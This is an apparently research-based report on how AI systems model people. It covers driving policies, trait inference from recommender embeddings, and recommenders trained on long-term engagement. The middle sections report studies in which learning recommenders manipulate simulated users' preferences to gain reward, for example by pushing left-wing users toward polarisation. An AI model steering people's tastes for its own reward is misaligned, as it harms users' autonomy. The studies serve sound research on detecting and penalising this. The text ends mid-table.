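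The Xiaomi team then used DriveRL's routes to train a second network, DriveZero, which drives from camera images. On another benchmark, a small version of DriveZero scored 93.9 when it learned from human routes and 93.6 when it learned from DriveRL's. DriveRL's routes led to a higher score than the human ones, 94.4, only when they also included trips to destinations that the human driver had not chosen. The improvement came from DriveRL's ability to demonstrate many more trips than the recordings contain, rather than from better driving on the same trips.

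The Xiaomi team usually trained DriveRL without self-play, in which copies of the policy drive other vehicles, because it brought little benefit on the nuPlan benchmark. They think this is because formulas control the benchmark's vehicles, so natural interaction is not rewarded. For use on real roads, they trained it with self-play, reasoning that copies respond to the car more naturally than replayed or rule-based traffic does. They report that a small fleet has driven in real traffic, including on a crowded city street. This is the only evidence here from live human drivers, and the team gives no distances, collision rates or comparison with a policy trained without self-play.

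### Robust driving and local rules

All of these projects used some information about human life, but they put it in different places.

| Policy | Human recordings used in training | Human rules written into the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow | None | Lane position and direction, red lights, comfort |
| Tartu | None | Lane position and direction, red lights, comfort |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of data | Starting positions, destinations and 200 short drives | Staying on the road |
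| SPACeR | Starting positions, pedestrians' and cyclists' paths, and a model trained on human traffic | Staying on the road |
| DriveRL | Starting positions, destinations and other road users' paths | Safety, compliance with traffic rules, comfort |

The remaining dispute is therefore mostly about how to supply this information. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues showed that carefully chosen rewards can supply much of it, though they suggest that adding recorded driving could make a policy more robust and help it move from simulation to real roads. Cornelisse and colleagues consider such rewards laborious to design and brittle, and prefer to collect a little human data. Sisask and colleagues expect to need more rewards for rules they can define, and human examples for those they can't.

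Self-play prepares a policy well for unfamiliar drivers. A Gigaflow policy has to drive safely among cautious, reckless and inattentive copies of itself without knowing in advance which is which. If human drivers fall within that range, the policy can avoid crashing into them without a detailed model of how they drive. Neither this argument nor the benchmark results rule out that the network contains information about other drivers. In a different self-play network, Jeon and colleagues found weak information about where other vehicles would be a second later. But a policy trained only among copies of itself learns how those copies move, so its predictions apply to people only where people drive in a similar way.

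At many junctions on Tartu's small residential streets, drivers must give way to traffic from the right. A policy has to get this local rule from the map, the reward or the people who drive there, because training with more varied copies of itself does not provide it.

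## What recommender systems encode about their users

A recommender system has to predict what a particular person will choose, so it is designed to model its users. It represents each user by a list of numbers, called a user embedding or user vector. Engineers train the system so that these numbers predict the user's behaviour, but they usually don't specify what each number should mean. Researchers have found traces of age, gender and recent life events in these vectors, although nobody gave the systems that information. The traces are often weak and may only reflect differences in taste.

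### A person as a short list of numbers

Matrix factorisation is the classic way to learn user vectors. Suppose three people have rated films from 1 to 5, but one of them, Cleo, has not seen two of the films.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Cleo | 4 | ? | 2 | ? |

The method gives each user a vector p and each film a vector q, here with two numbers each, and predicts a rating from their product:

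predicted rating = p · q = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂

If the films have the vectors (2, 0), (2, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2), then the vectors (2, 1) for Ana and (1, 2) for Ben reproduce all their ratings. Cleo's two ratings fit Ana's vector, (2, 1), so her predicted ratings are 5 for Film B and 4 for Film D.

Training finds the vectors by correcting errors. If the real rating is r, the error is e = r − p · q, and each correction changes both vectors:

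p ← p + ηeq and q ← q + ηep

Here η is a small step size, say 0.1. Suppose Cleo's vector is still (1, 1) and Film A's is (2, 0). The predicted rating is 2 and her actual rating is 4, so the error is 2. Cleo's vector becomes (1.4, 1) and the film's becomes (2.2, 0.2), which raises the prediction to 3.28. Because the film's vector has changed, Cleo's rating also affects the predictions for Ana and Ben.

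The method uses no information about the films' genres. Yet if A and B are thrillers and C and D are romances, the first number in a user's vector roughly measures a taste for thrillers and the second a taste for romances. Swapping the two numbers in every vector would leave all the predictions unchanged, so neither position has a fixed meaning. If women in the data rate romances higher than men do, the second number is also a clue to a user's gender.

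### Vectors computed from a history

Matrix factorisation stores a vector for each user, while many newer recommenders compute one from the user's sequence of past actions. *PALATE* (2026) describes two standard transformer models that do this. SASRec predicts the next item from the earlier ones, and BERT4Rec predicts hidden items from those on either side.

Netflix uses a much larger model, which Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, describe. Its main network has a billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion events in each cycle. Each event combines what the user did, the context (such as the page and country) and information about the title. A transformer reads the sequence and outputs a user vector h. The model shortens this vector and multiplies it by a vector v for each title:

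score = g(h) · v

The last step is therefore the same as in matrix factorisation. In one version of the training, the target is the titles the person goes on to watch, and a title's weight halves with each hour of delay.

The results suggest that this user vector combines lasting tastes with passing interests. When Xu and colleagues tested predictions that were up to 48 hours old, accuracy fell by at most 4 per cent for long-term taste but by 41 per cent for short-term engagement. They also estimated the best score that larger models could reach, where 1 means always ranking the right title first. The estimate was close to 1 for behaviour driven by time or availability, but only 0.31 for long-term taste. Some of the model's most accurate predictions therefore reflect what the whole audience does at a given time and reveal little about the individual.

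### Who decides what the vector contains

Engineers choose to represent each user as a vector, and they set its length and what it should help predict. Training determines what information the vector contains. The system is therefore designed to model people's choices, while any information it encodes about traits outside its inputs and training target is implicit. The social network X has recently given training a larger role. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, X said when it released code in January 2026 that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relies on a transformer that reads users' histories.

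A user's vector may encode a trait even when that trait is left out of the inputs. Netflix tells customers that it does not use demographic information such as age or gender to make recommendations, but someone with access to the user vectors might still be able to guess a customer's age from them.

### Reading traits that nobody supplied

An early demonstration used Facebook likes without a recommender system. In *Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) compressed the likes of more than 58,000 volunteers into 100 numbers per person, using a method closely related to matrix factorisation, and trained classifiers on these numbers. Given one man and one woman, a classifier could tell which was which 93 per cent of the time. The figure was 85 per cent for a Democrat and a Republican, and 88 per cent for a gay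 man and a heterosexual man. Few of these predictions relied on obvious evidence. For example, fewer than 5 per cent of the users labelled as gay had liked explicitly gay groups.

*Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations* (Resheff, Elazar and colleagues, 2018) tests whether a recommender encodes its users' gender and age. The recommender was trained on MovieLens 1M, a public set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 people who also reported their age, gender and occupation. It learned only from which films people had watched. Classifiers trained on the vectors it used to represent users predicted gender with 77.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.7 per cent for always guessing "male". For seven age groups, accuracy was 44.9 per cent, compared with 34.7 per cent for always guessing the largest group.

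The vectors therefore contain some information about both traits, but not much. Predicting gender from them produces about a fifth fewer errors than always guessing "male". Resheff and colleagues did not train a classifier on the raw viewing histories, so their results do not show whether the recommender made gender easier to predict than it already was from those histories.

They argue mathematically that any meaningful recommender must leak relevant traits in this way. Their theorem applies when

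I(v; v̂) > H(v | d)

The left side is how much information the predictions v̂ give about a person's choice v, and the right side is how much uncertainty about the choice remains once the trait d is known. This condition is hard to meet. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men like a film, in an audience that is half women. Knowing someone's gender reduces the uncertainty about whether they like the film only from 1 bit to 0.97 bits. The theorem then applies only if the predictions are right at least about 99.7 per cent of the time, assuming both kinds of error are equally common. Resheff and colleagues' recommender put the last film a person watched among its top ten suggestions for about 3 per cent of users. The evidence that real recommenders leak traits therefore comes from their experiment rather than the theorem.

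Guo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Fusion of Signals in Data Embedding*, found a similar signal in the same dataset with a different kind of recommender, trained only on ratings. The correlation between the user vectors and users' age, gender and occupation was higher than in any of 100 trials with those traits shuffled among users.

They also tested whether the average vector of a group, such as women aged 50, is roughly the sum of a vector for "female" and a vector for "50". They left out each of 14 such groups in turn and predicted its average from the others. The prediction was closest to the correct group 79 per cent of the time, compared with at most 14 per cent after shuffling. Adding occupation increased the number of groups to 241, and the success rate fell to 23 per cent, compared with at most 8 per cent after shuffling. Averaging cancels out most of the differences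 between individuals, so these results don't show that a single person's vector is close to such a sum.

### Removing the traits

Resheff and colleagues then tried to remove age and gender through adversarial training. While the recommender learns, classifiers try to read the traits from each user vector p, and training changes the vector to improve the recommendations and make the classifiers worse:

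p ← p − α [∂L(recommendation)/∂p − λ Σ ∂L(trait)/∂p]

Each L measures error, α is the step size, and λ sets how strongly training works against the classifiers. The table shows the results, in per cent, without removal (λ = 0) and with λ = 0.1. The last column is the share of users whose final film was among the top ten suggestions.

| Numbers in each vector | Traits removed | Gender accuracy | Age accuracy | Final film in top ten |
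|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 77.0 | 41.3 | 3.05 |
| 10 | Yes | 71.3 | 34.3 | 2.88 |
| 20 | No | 77.6 | 44.2 | 3.00 |
| 20 | Yes | 71.5 | 34.0 | 2.04 |
| 50 | No | 77.8 | 44.9 | 2.65 |
| 50 | Yes | 72.2 | 34.6 | 2.22 |
| Always guessing the largest group | – | 71.7 | 34.7 | – |

With the shortest vectors, removing the information about age and gender reduced both classifiers to guessing. The recommender's accuracy fell by only 0.17 percentage points, or about ten of the 6,040 users, which could be due to chance. With vectors of 20 numbers, the recommender lost about a third of its accuracy. The best recommender with removal was still almost as good as the best one without it, which suggests that this recommender barely needed the information that reveals age and gender. The longer vectors revealed more about these traits but gave worse recommendations even before removal, so the extra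 information was not helping.

Removal can also fail. With vectors of 50 numbers and λ = 1, accuracy at predicting gender rose to 86 per cent, probably because training had become unstable. Resheff and colleagues also warn that a new classifier may recover a trait that the original one no longer detects, as Elazar and another researcher had earlier found with text. When Resheff and colleagues tried several standard classifiers on the shortest vectors, none did noticeably better than guessing.

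### People as mixtures of habits

Instead of testing for traits chosen in advance, researchers at Amazon have tried to find out what user vectors contain. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, start from the idea that each person's behaviour is a mixture of a few modes, such as "dog lover" or "new parent". If wₖ is the share of a person's behaviour that comes from mode k, the probability that they take an action z is

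p(z) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(z)

where pₖ(z) is the probability of that action in mode k. If the user vector u is an average over the person's actions, it is approximately a mixture too:

u ≈ Σₖ wₖ dₖ

Here dₖ is the average vector of actions in mode k. Suppose the vector for dog lovers is (1, 0) and the vector for new parents is (0.6, 0.8). If 70 per cent of a user's purchases are in the dog-lover mode and 30 per cent are in the new-parent mode, the user's vector is (0.88, 0.24). Anyone who knows the two mode vectors can calculate those percentages from the user's vector.

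With more modes than numbers in the vector, many different mixtures could produce the same vector. A sparse autoencoder deals with this by favouring explanations that use few modes. It is a small network that turns the user vector into a long list of weights ŵ, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from them:

ŵ = ReLU(Wu + b) and û = Dŵ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D is an estimated mode vector. Training adjusts W, b and D to minimise ‖û − u‖² + λ Σⱼ ŵⱼ, where the second term penalises using many modes.

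To test the method against a known answer, the researchers defined 75 modes and created 100,000 artificial users with two to six modes each. They had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write a purchase history for each user, in which 5 to 20 per cent of purchases were unrelated to the user's modes. They then trained SASRec on the histories and applied a sparse autoencoder to the resulting user vectors. The autoencoder found directions close to 73 of the 75 modes.

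The method was less accurate about individuals. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the similarity between a user's estimated and true mixture averaged 0.58, while the best possible linear method would reach 0.78. The test assumes that people are mixtures of a few modes, so it can show that the method finds such modes but not that real people have them.

### Modes in real shoppers and film viewers

Kozaczuk and colleagues then applied the method to 1.8 million Amazon purchases by 5,027 American consumers who had answered a survey. For each feature the autoencoder had found, a language model compared the purchases of people with high weights and people with zero weights, then named the feature. A second language model chose the features relevant to a description such as "new parent", and the researchers ranked users by their weights on those features.

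The researchers tested two life events, becoming a parent and moving home. On average, the highest-ranked users were 5.3 times as likely to have reported the event as users in the whole sample. With a more direct method, which compared the description with the names of the product categories each person had bought, the figure was 2.1 times. The researchers had left out events such as divorce and changing jobs, either because too few people reported them or because they were not associated with a change in purchases. The result therefore concerns events that change what people buy, as when new parents buy baby products.

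The method did much worse on traits further from behaviour. On MovieLens, the researchers tried to find people by age, gender and occupation, which no part of the system had been given. A randomly chosen member of a group ranked above a non-member 58 per cent of the time with SASRec's vectors and 60 per cent with BERT4Rec's, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These scores also depend on how well the language model predicts which tastes go with which groups, so a classifier trained on people's real ages would probably do better.

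The evidence for the underlying theory is mixed. The theory predicts a few modes per person, but the autoencoder used about 80 features for the average MovieLens viewer, although the researchers expect modes to split into finer ones in transformers' vectors. A simple clustering method also ranked MovieLens viewers about as well. Some features recorded how much people watched and were unrelated to what they liked.

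Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that their method makes it easier to infer sensitive traits such as recent life events. Anyone who has the user vectors and the histories of some example users could search for new parents by typing a description. Companies often share user vectors with outside service providers (Beková and Alves, 2026, *Encoded but Exposed*), and people tend to think of the vectors as private because nobody can read them directly. On the other hand, a named feature is easier to find and delete than information spread across a whole vector.

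### A model of gender or a model of taste

If men and women differ in taste, a vector that records only taste also reveals something about gender. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 70 per cent of women but 30 per cent of men prefer romances to thrillers. Guessing that people who prefer romances are women and the rest are men would then be correct 70 per cent of the time. The recommender needs no concept of gender for this, because the person reading the vector infers gender from taste.

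A probe can sometimes read information that a system does not use, but this distinction is hard to draw in matrix factorisation. If a classifier reads gender along a direction w in the user vectors, moving a user's vector by ε along w changes the score of a film with vector q by ε(w · q), so some scores will change unless every film's vector is at right angles to w. The scores would also change if w recorded only a liking for romances, so this intervention cannot establish that the recommender represents gender as such.

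A more informative test is whether knowing the trait improves predictions for people whose behaviour is already known. If gender affects choices only through taste, a recommender that has captured someone's taste will predict no better when given their gender, even though its vector for that person reveals it. This could explain why Netflix treated demographic data as almost irrelevant, as reported in *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste* (Morris, 2016).

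Slokom, Özgöbek and Larson (2022), in *Gender In Gender Out*, tested this by training the same recommender with and without users' gender as an input. They then trained a classifier to guess gender from the recommended items alone. The table shows recommendation quality (nDCG, which is higher when relevant items are nearer the top) and the classifier's F1 score. Always guessing the more common gender scores 0.42 on the film datasets and 0.37 on LastFM, a music dataset.

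| Dataset | Users | Quality without gender | Quality with gender | F1 without gender | F1 with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 5,755 | 0.0743 | 0.0731 | 0.496 | 0.502 |
| MovieLens 100K | 845 | 0.0888 | 0.1042 | 0.486 | 0.535 |
| LastFM | 836 | 0.1985 | 0.2082 | 0.494 | 0.508 |

The recommendations contained a trace of users' gender even when the recommender had not received it. On the largest dataset, supplying gender made this trace slightly stronger, but the increase was small compared with the variation between test runs and may be due to chance. The recommendations also became slightly worse. They drew on 1,703 films instead of 1,988, as one would expect if the recommender had begun to rely more on what is popular within each gender.

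Supplying gender did improve recommendations on the two smaller datasets, perhaps because a recommender that learns from fewer people captures taste less well. The other traits show no simple pattern. On MovieLens 100K, for example, supplying age improved the recommendations but made age harder to detect in them. Slokom and colleagues conclude that a trait's usefulness to a recommender is not clearly related to its visibility in the output.

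These results support the claim that recommenders trained on behaviour encode information from which others can infer users' traits, and that this information probably affects the recommendations. None of the experiments shows that a recommender represents a user as a woman or a new parent in addition to representing the habits associated with being one.

### Recommenders that read about their users

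Some recommenders now use plain-language descriptions of their users. *Textual User Taste* (2026) presents a system at Spotify that writes a taste profile for each listener, shows it to them and passes it to other recommendation models. Such a profile is a deliberately designed model of the listener, and people can read and check it more easily than a vector.

A recommender built on a language model may also have learned from human writing what women or teenagers are supposed to like, before it sees any ratings. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) describes a test for whether such stereotypes affect recommendations. The researchers give a model the same history of books, films or games twice, changing only a sentence such as "The user is a woman" to "The user is a man". They compare the recommendations and the model's internal representations. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter*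 (2026) adds a version that doesn't mention the trait, and cautions that a difference in recommendations alone is not evidence of discrimination.

Changing only the stated trait is a cleaner test of whether a recommender uses that trait than reading it from a vector. But it doesn't test whether the recommender uses traits it has inferred. The sentence about gender could have no effect on the recommendations, and men and women could still get different ones because their histories differ.

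## Recommender systems that learn to change what users want

A recommender system that is rewarded for long-term engagement can increase its reward by changing its users' tastes. In simulations, learning systems have learned to do this, even without a component that models the user. Recent field experiments show that a feed can change people's opinions, but not that a deployed system has learned to change them because doing so increases its reward.

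### The next click and the next month

A recommender trained to get the next click needs information about what a person likes now. If it is rewarded for total engagement over months, it also benefits from information about how its recommendations change that person's tastes.

Suppose a news app recommends one article a day for two days. A user clicks on local news 50 per cent of the time and on celebrity gossip 40 per cent of the time. Local news leaves the user's tastes unchanged, but a gossip article on the first day raises the chance that the user will click on gossip the next day to 70 per cent.

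| First day | Second day | Expected clicks, first day | Expected clicks, second day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | Local news | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Local news | Gossip | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Gossip | Local news | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Gossip | Gossip | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

A system that maximises the next click starts with local news and stays with it, while one that maximises total clicks starts with gossip, which gets slightly fewer clicks at first but creates a taste that is easier to satisfy. If a click tomorrow counts as a fraction γ of a click today, gossip wins when 0.4 + 0.7γ is more than 0.5 + 0.5γ, which happens when γ is above 0.5. Over ten days, if the new taste lasts, gossip gets 6.7 clicks and local news gets 5.

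A next-click system can change tastes too. If this user had started with a slight preference for gossip, the system would have shown gossip and strengthened the preference. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes such effects as unintended consequences of algorithms that assume fixed tastes. Because a next-click system is rewarded only for the next click, its training gives it no incentive to change the user's tastes by first showing an article the user is less likely to click.

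### Selecting recommenders that shift their audience

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied systems that can improve their results by changing the people they serve. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it.

The simulated news site had ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, one user visited, the recommender put one type of article at the top, and the user clicked on an article. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and their interest in its topic always grew a little. The recommender was a small network trained only to predict the click.

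The researchers then added population-based training. They ran 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate. Accuracy rose faster, but the user base and users' interests also changed faster, and those interests changed more overall. This method favours any accurate recommender, including one that is accurate because its audience has become more predictable. The extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate.

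A simpler test shows how hard it can be to stop a system from pursuing future rewards. In each round, a learner either cooperates or defects. Cooperating loses it half a point now but gains it a full point in the next round. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. Ordinary versions did, but learners in large populations with frequent selection often cooperated. Even without selection, a standard algorithm called Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, although only from starting conditions the researchers had picked.

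Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This largely solved the problem in the simple tests, but it did not reduce the shift on the simulated news site.

### A recommender that polarised its users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gave a learner a more direct opportunity to change what a user wants. The learner recommended 30 political articles to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point per click. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. Each right-wing article tended to raise a left-wing user's click rate for left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75 per cent, and the reverse held for right-wing users.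 This rule simplifies research findings that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

The learner used Q-learning, which stores a value Q(s, a) for each recommendation a in each situation s. Here the situation was six counts: how many articles from each source the user had seen, and how many they had clicked. After each recommendation, the algorithm updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

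The reward r is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise, s′ is the new situation, b ranges over the possible next recommendations, and η is a small step size. With γ at 0.999, later clicks counted almost as much as immediate ones.

With a left-wing user, the trained system spent most of the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, though the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which the user clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The system could not change the centrist user's tastes, and recommended what that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with users it had not been trained on.

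The timing makes sense because clicks lost early can be made up later. Suppose one right-wing article raises the strongly left-wing user's click rate for left-wing articles from 40 to 44 per cent. Showing it loses 0.3 expected clicks and gains 0.04 on each left-wing article shown afterwards, so it increases the expected total only if at least eight of those follow.

However, the polarising policy got little more engagement than a crude one that recommended ten articles at random and then kept to the most successful source. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because retraining kept producing the polarising policy even though a less manipulative one did nearly as well. It also means their simulation gives little evidence that operators would lose much engagement by avoiding such policies.

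In both studies, the researchers wrote the rule for how recommendations changed users. The results therefore show that a learner can find and use such an effect if it exists, but not whether recommendations change real people strongly or predictably enough for the effect to be worth using. Kasirzadeh and Evans also chose a form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy with enough training, whereas the deep networks that large platforms use have no such guarantee.

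### Does tampering require a model of the user?

The trained system contained a table of values and no explicit estimate of anyone's political views. It learned by trial and error which sequences of recommendations got clicks. The news app in the earlier example could do the same by showing gossip first to half its users and local news first to the other half, then keeping whichever got more clicks over two days. On this reading, a system can manipulate people without a model of them, so keeping models of people out of AI systems would not prevent manipulation.

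On the other reading, the table is itself an implicit human model in the broad sense, though it need not represent anyone's beliefs or goals. It qualifies because its values predict how many clicks will follow each recommendation to a user with a given record, and those predictions depend on how left-wing and right-wing users respond.

The second reading seems better for Kasirzadeh and Evans's system, which identified each user's leanings before acting on them. The first fits population-based training better, because the selection step only compares accuracy scores and needs no information about why one recommender's audience became easier to predict. Neither system had a separate user model that engineers could inspect or remove. But a system that learns by trial and error has to test a tactic on many users before it can learn that the tactic works, whereas a system with a good explicit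 model could predict that in advance.

Changing tastes may take very little information. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, analyse a model in which people come to like an item more each time they see it, provided they liked it at least slightly to begin with. If a₀ is a person's initial liking, on a scale from −1 to 1, their liking aₙ after n showings satisfies

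1/aₙ² − 1 = (1/a₀² − 1) / (1 + η)²ⁿ

where η is how strongly each showing affects them. With η = 0.1, an initial liking of 0.2 grows to 0.47 after ten showings and 0.96 after thirty. A recommender that repeats one mildly liked item therefore does almost as well in the long run as the best possible policy, and it needs to know only that the person doesn't dislike the item. The model leaves out boredom, which would work in the opposite direction.

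### Evidence from deployed feeds

Several operators now train recommenders on longer-term rewards. *RecoMind* (2025) compared a reinforcement-learning policy with one that considered only the next step, on a video platform with 40 million users. The reinforcement-learning policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 per cent, although it looked ahead only within a single session. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou that was rewarded for the long-term value of a viewer's relationship with a video's author. Average watch time rose by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026)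 reports gains in engagement and retention in experiments lasting three to four weeks.

These results show that platforms use objectives that could reward a system for changing users' tastes, but not that tastes changed. Engagement would also rise if the new systems matched users' existing tastes better, for example by varying their recommendations before people got bored.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a feed can change what people think. Its 2023 experiment randomly assigned 4,965 American users of the social network X to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely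 to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party allegiance did not detectably change.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which agrees with an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after leaving the algorithmic feed. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss effects the algorithm has already had.

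X's algorithm evidently changed some opinions, but the experiment doesn't show that it had learned to do so. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional media, which could have happened for many reasons, including that it predicted people would engage with those posts immediately. Nothing in the results suggests that it chose posts because they would make users easier to satisfy later.

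Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, tried to distinguish between a recommender changing people's tastes and discovering tastes they already had. A large Chinese short-video platform asked 28 celebrities to record messages telling viewers to go to sleep. For a week in 2022, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, boosting at most one per person. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75 per cent and was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later.

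The researchers think the platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content, and that these people's responses to the reminders gave the recommender new information, which it used to adjust their feeds. It then recommended more videos from categories related to celebrity entertainment, such as games and anime. People also watched a larger share of what it recommended. This increase was not concentrated in the related categories, although one would expect it to be if the videos had worked like advertisements for them. Time spent on live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, did not change significantly.

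This supports discovery over persuasion, but Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the videos may also have made people more willing to use the platform. The effect is surprisingly large given that only 18 per cent of the boosted group saw a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. The platform's staff decided to boost the videos, so even a real change in tastes would not show that the recommender had learned to cause one.

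Clicks alone often can't show whether a user's taste has changed. In the news app example, the user's click rate for gossip might rise from 40 to 70 per cent because their taste has changed, or because the app has learned which gossip they like. Preferences can also shift in ways people want. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a six-week study in which Spotify users explored more new music. The increase gradually faded, but some change in their listening profiles remained.

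Kasirzadeh and Evans define a system as exploiting user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not affect preferences. Researchers can create that condition in a simulation, but not on a real platform. An operator could approximate the comparison by randomly assigning people to recommenders with short-term or long-term rewards, and testing everyone's tastes on the same random selection of items before and after. This would be stronger evidence than these field studies provide, since none of them made that comparison.

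### A remedy that models the user

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose that operators predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences before releasing it. Their method trains a transformer on records of what a recommender showed people and what they chose. The transformer estimates each person's next preferences, and a formula fixed in advance converts these into the probability of each choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the method simulates a choice, adds it to the person's history and repeats.

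The researchers count two kinds of preferences as "safe", those a person started with and those the person would develop if recommendations were random. They train a recommender to choose items that would appeal to the person under both of these and under their current preferences. Items that appeal only because the recommender has changed someone's tastes therefore receive less reward.

They tested this on simulated users. The table shows total engagement with each policy's recommendations and how engaging the same items would have been under the two sets of safe preferences.

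| Policy | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences after random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-term policy earned the most engagement by shifting users' tastes so that their choices became more predictable. The same users would have found its recommendations worthless under their original tastes. The next-step policy shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. The penalty kept the long-term policy's users much closer to their starting preferences but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, a larger drop than the "slight" one the paper describes. As in the other simulations, recommendations could change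 users' preferences by design. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to manipulate.

Those policies trained directly on the simulated users, which would be risky with real people. The researchers therefore also trained policies on the learned user model and tested them on the original simulated users. The penalised policy still scored 15.52 in total, while the one without a penalty scored 3.36. The user model ranked the policies correctly, but it underestimated the harm done by the manipulative policy that had trained directly on the simulated users. It estimated that policy's total score at 8.91, when the true figure was 6.33.

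The remedy thus requires an explicit model of how people's preferences respond to recommendations, which a system would also need to plan manipulation. Both policies were trained with the same learned model, and only the penalty differed. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a recommender can shift someone's tastes if it knows only that the person mildly likes an item. But to keep those tastes roughly where they are, it has to learn the person's initial preferences and choose a mix of items whose effects cancel out.

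In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that even this is not enough information. Some people want their tastes to change. One of the two authors, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would prefer to enjoy them. A penalty based on random recommendations cannot distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one. Ashton and Franklin therefore want recommenders to learn which preferences people want to have, and to ask for consent before changing their preferences. They concede that a recommender with this information might try to change those deeper wishes instead.

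## Whether broad competence requires a model of people

A system built for one task can sometimes do without a model of people, as the poker programs did. The strongest general argument that a broadly capable system needs one comes from a theorem in *General agents contain world models* (2025). Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. If people are part of that environment, the model may include them.

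### The world-model theorem

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and doesn't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. Let P be the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A world model is a set of estimates P̂ of these probabilities, with a limit on their error.

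The agent receives a goal and chooses actions to achieve it. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state eventually and another on the next step, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, this agent must succeed at least 60 per cent of the time.

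Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine estimates with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and n is 101, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points for a perfect agent and 9.2 points for one with δ = 0.5. For any δ below 1, the maximum error shrinks towards zero as n grows. So even an agent that often fails at very long tasks must contain an accurate model, provided it never does worse than the limit set by δ.

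### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a delivery robot stands in a corridor in front of an open doorway. Each time the robot waits one time step while the doorway is clear, there is a 30 per cent chance that a person enters the doorway. An observer who doesn't know this figure can recover it by giving the robot a choice between two goals. The robot can show a green light and then wait at the clear doorway ten times, in which case it succeeds if the person enters at most r times. Or it can show a red light and do the same, in which case it succeeds if the person enters more than r times.

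The robot cannot influence the person in this example, so its choice of light is a bet on what the person will do.

| r | Chance of success with green (at most r) | Chance of success with red (more than r) | Better light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 97% | Red |
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Red |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Red |
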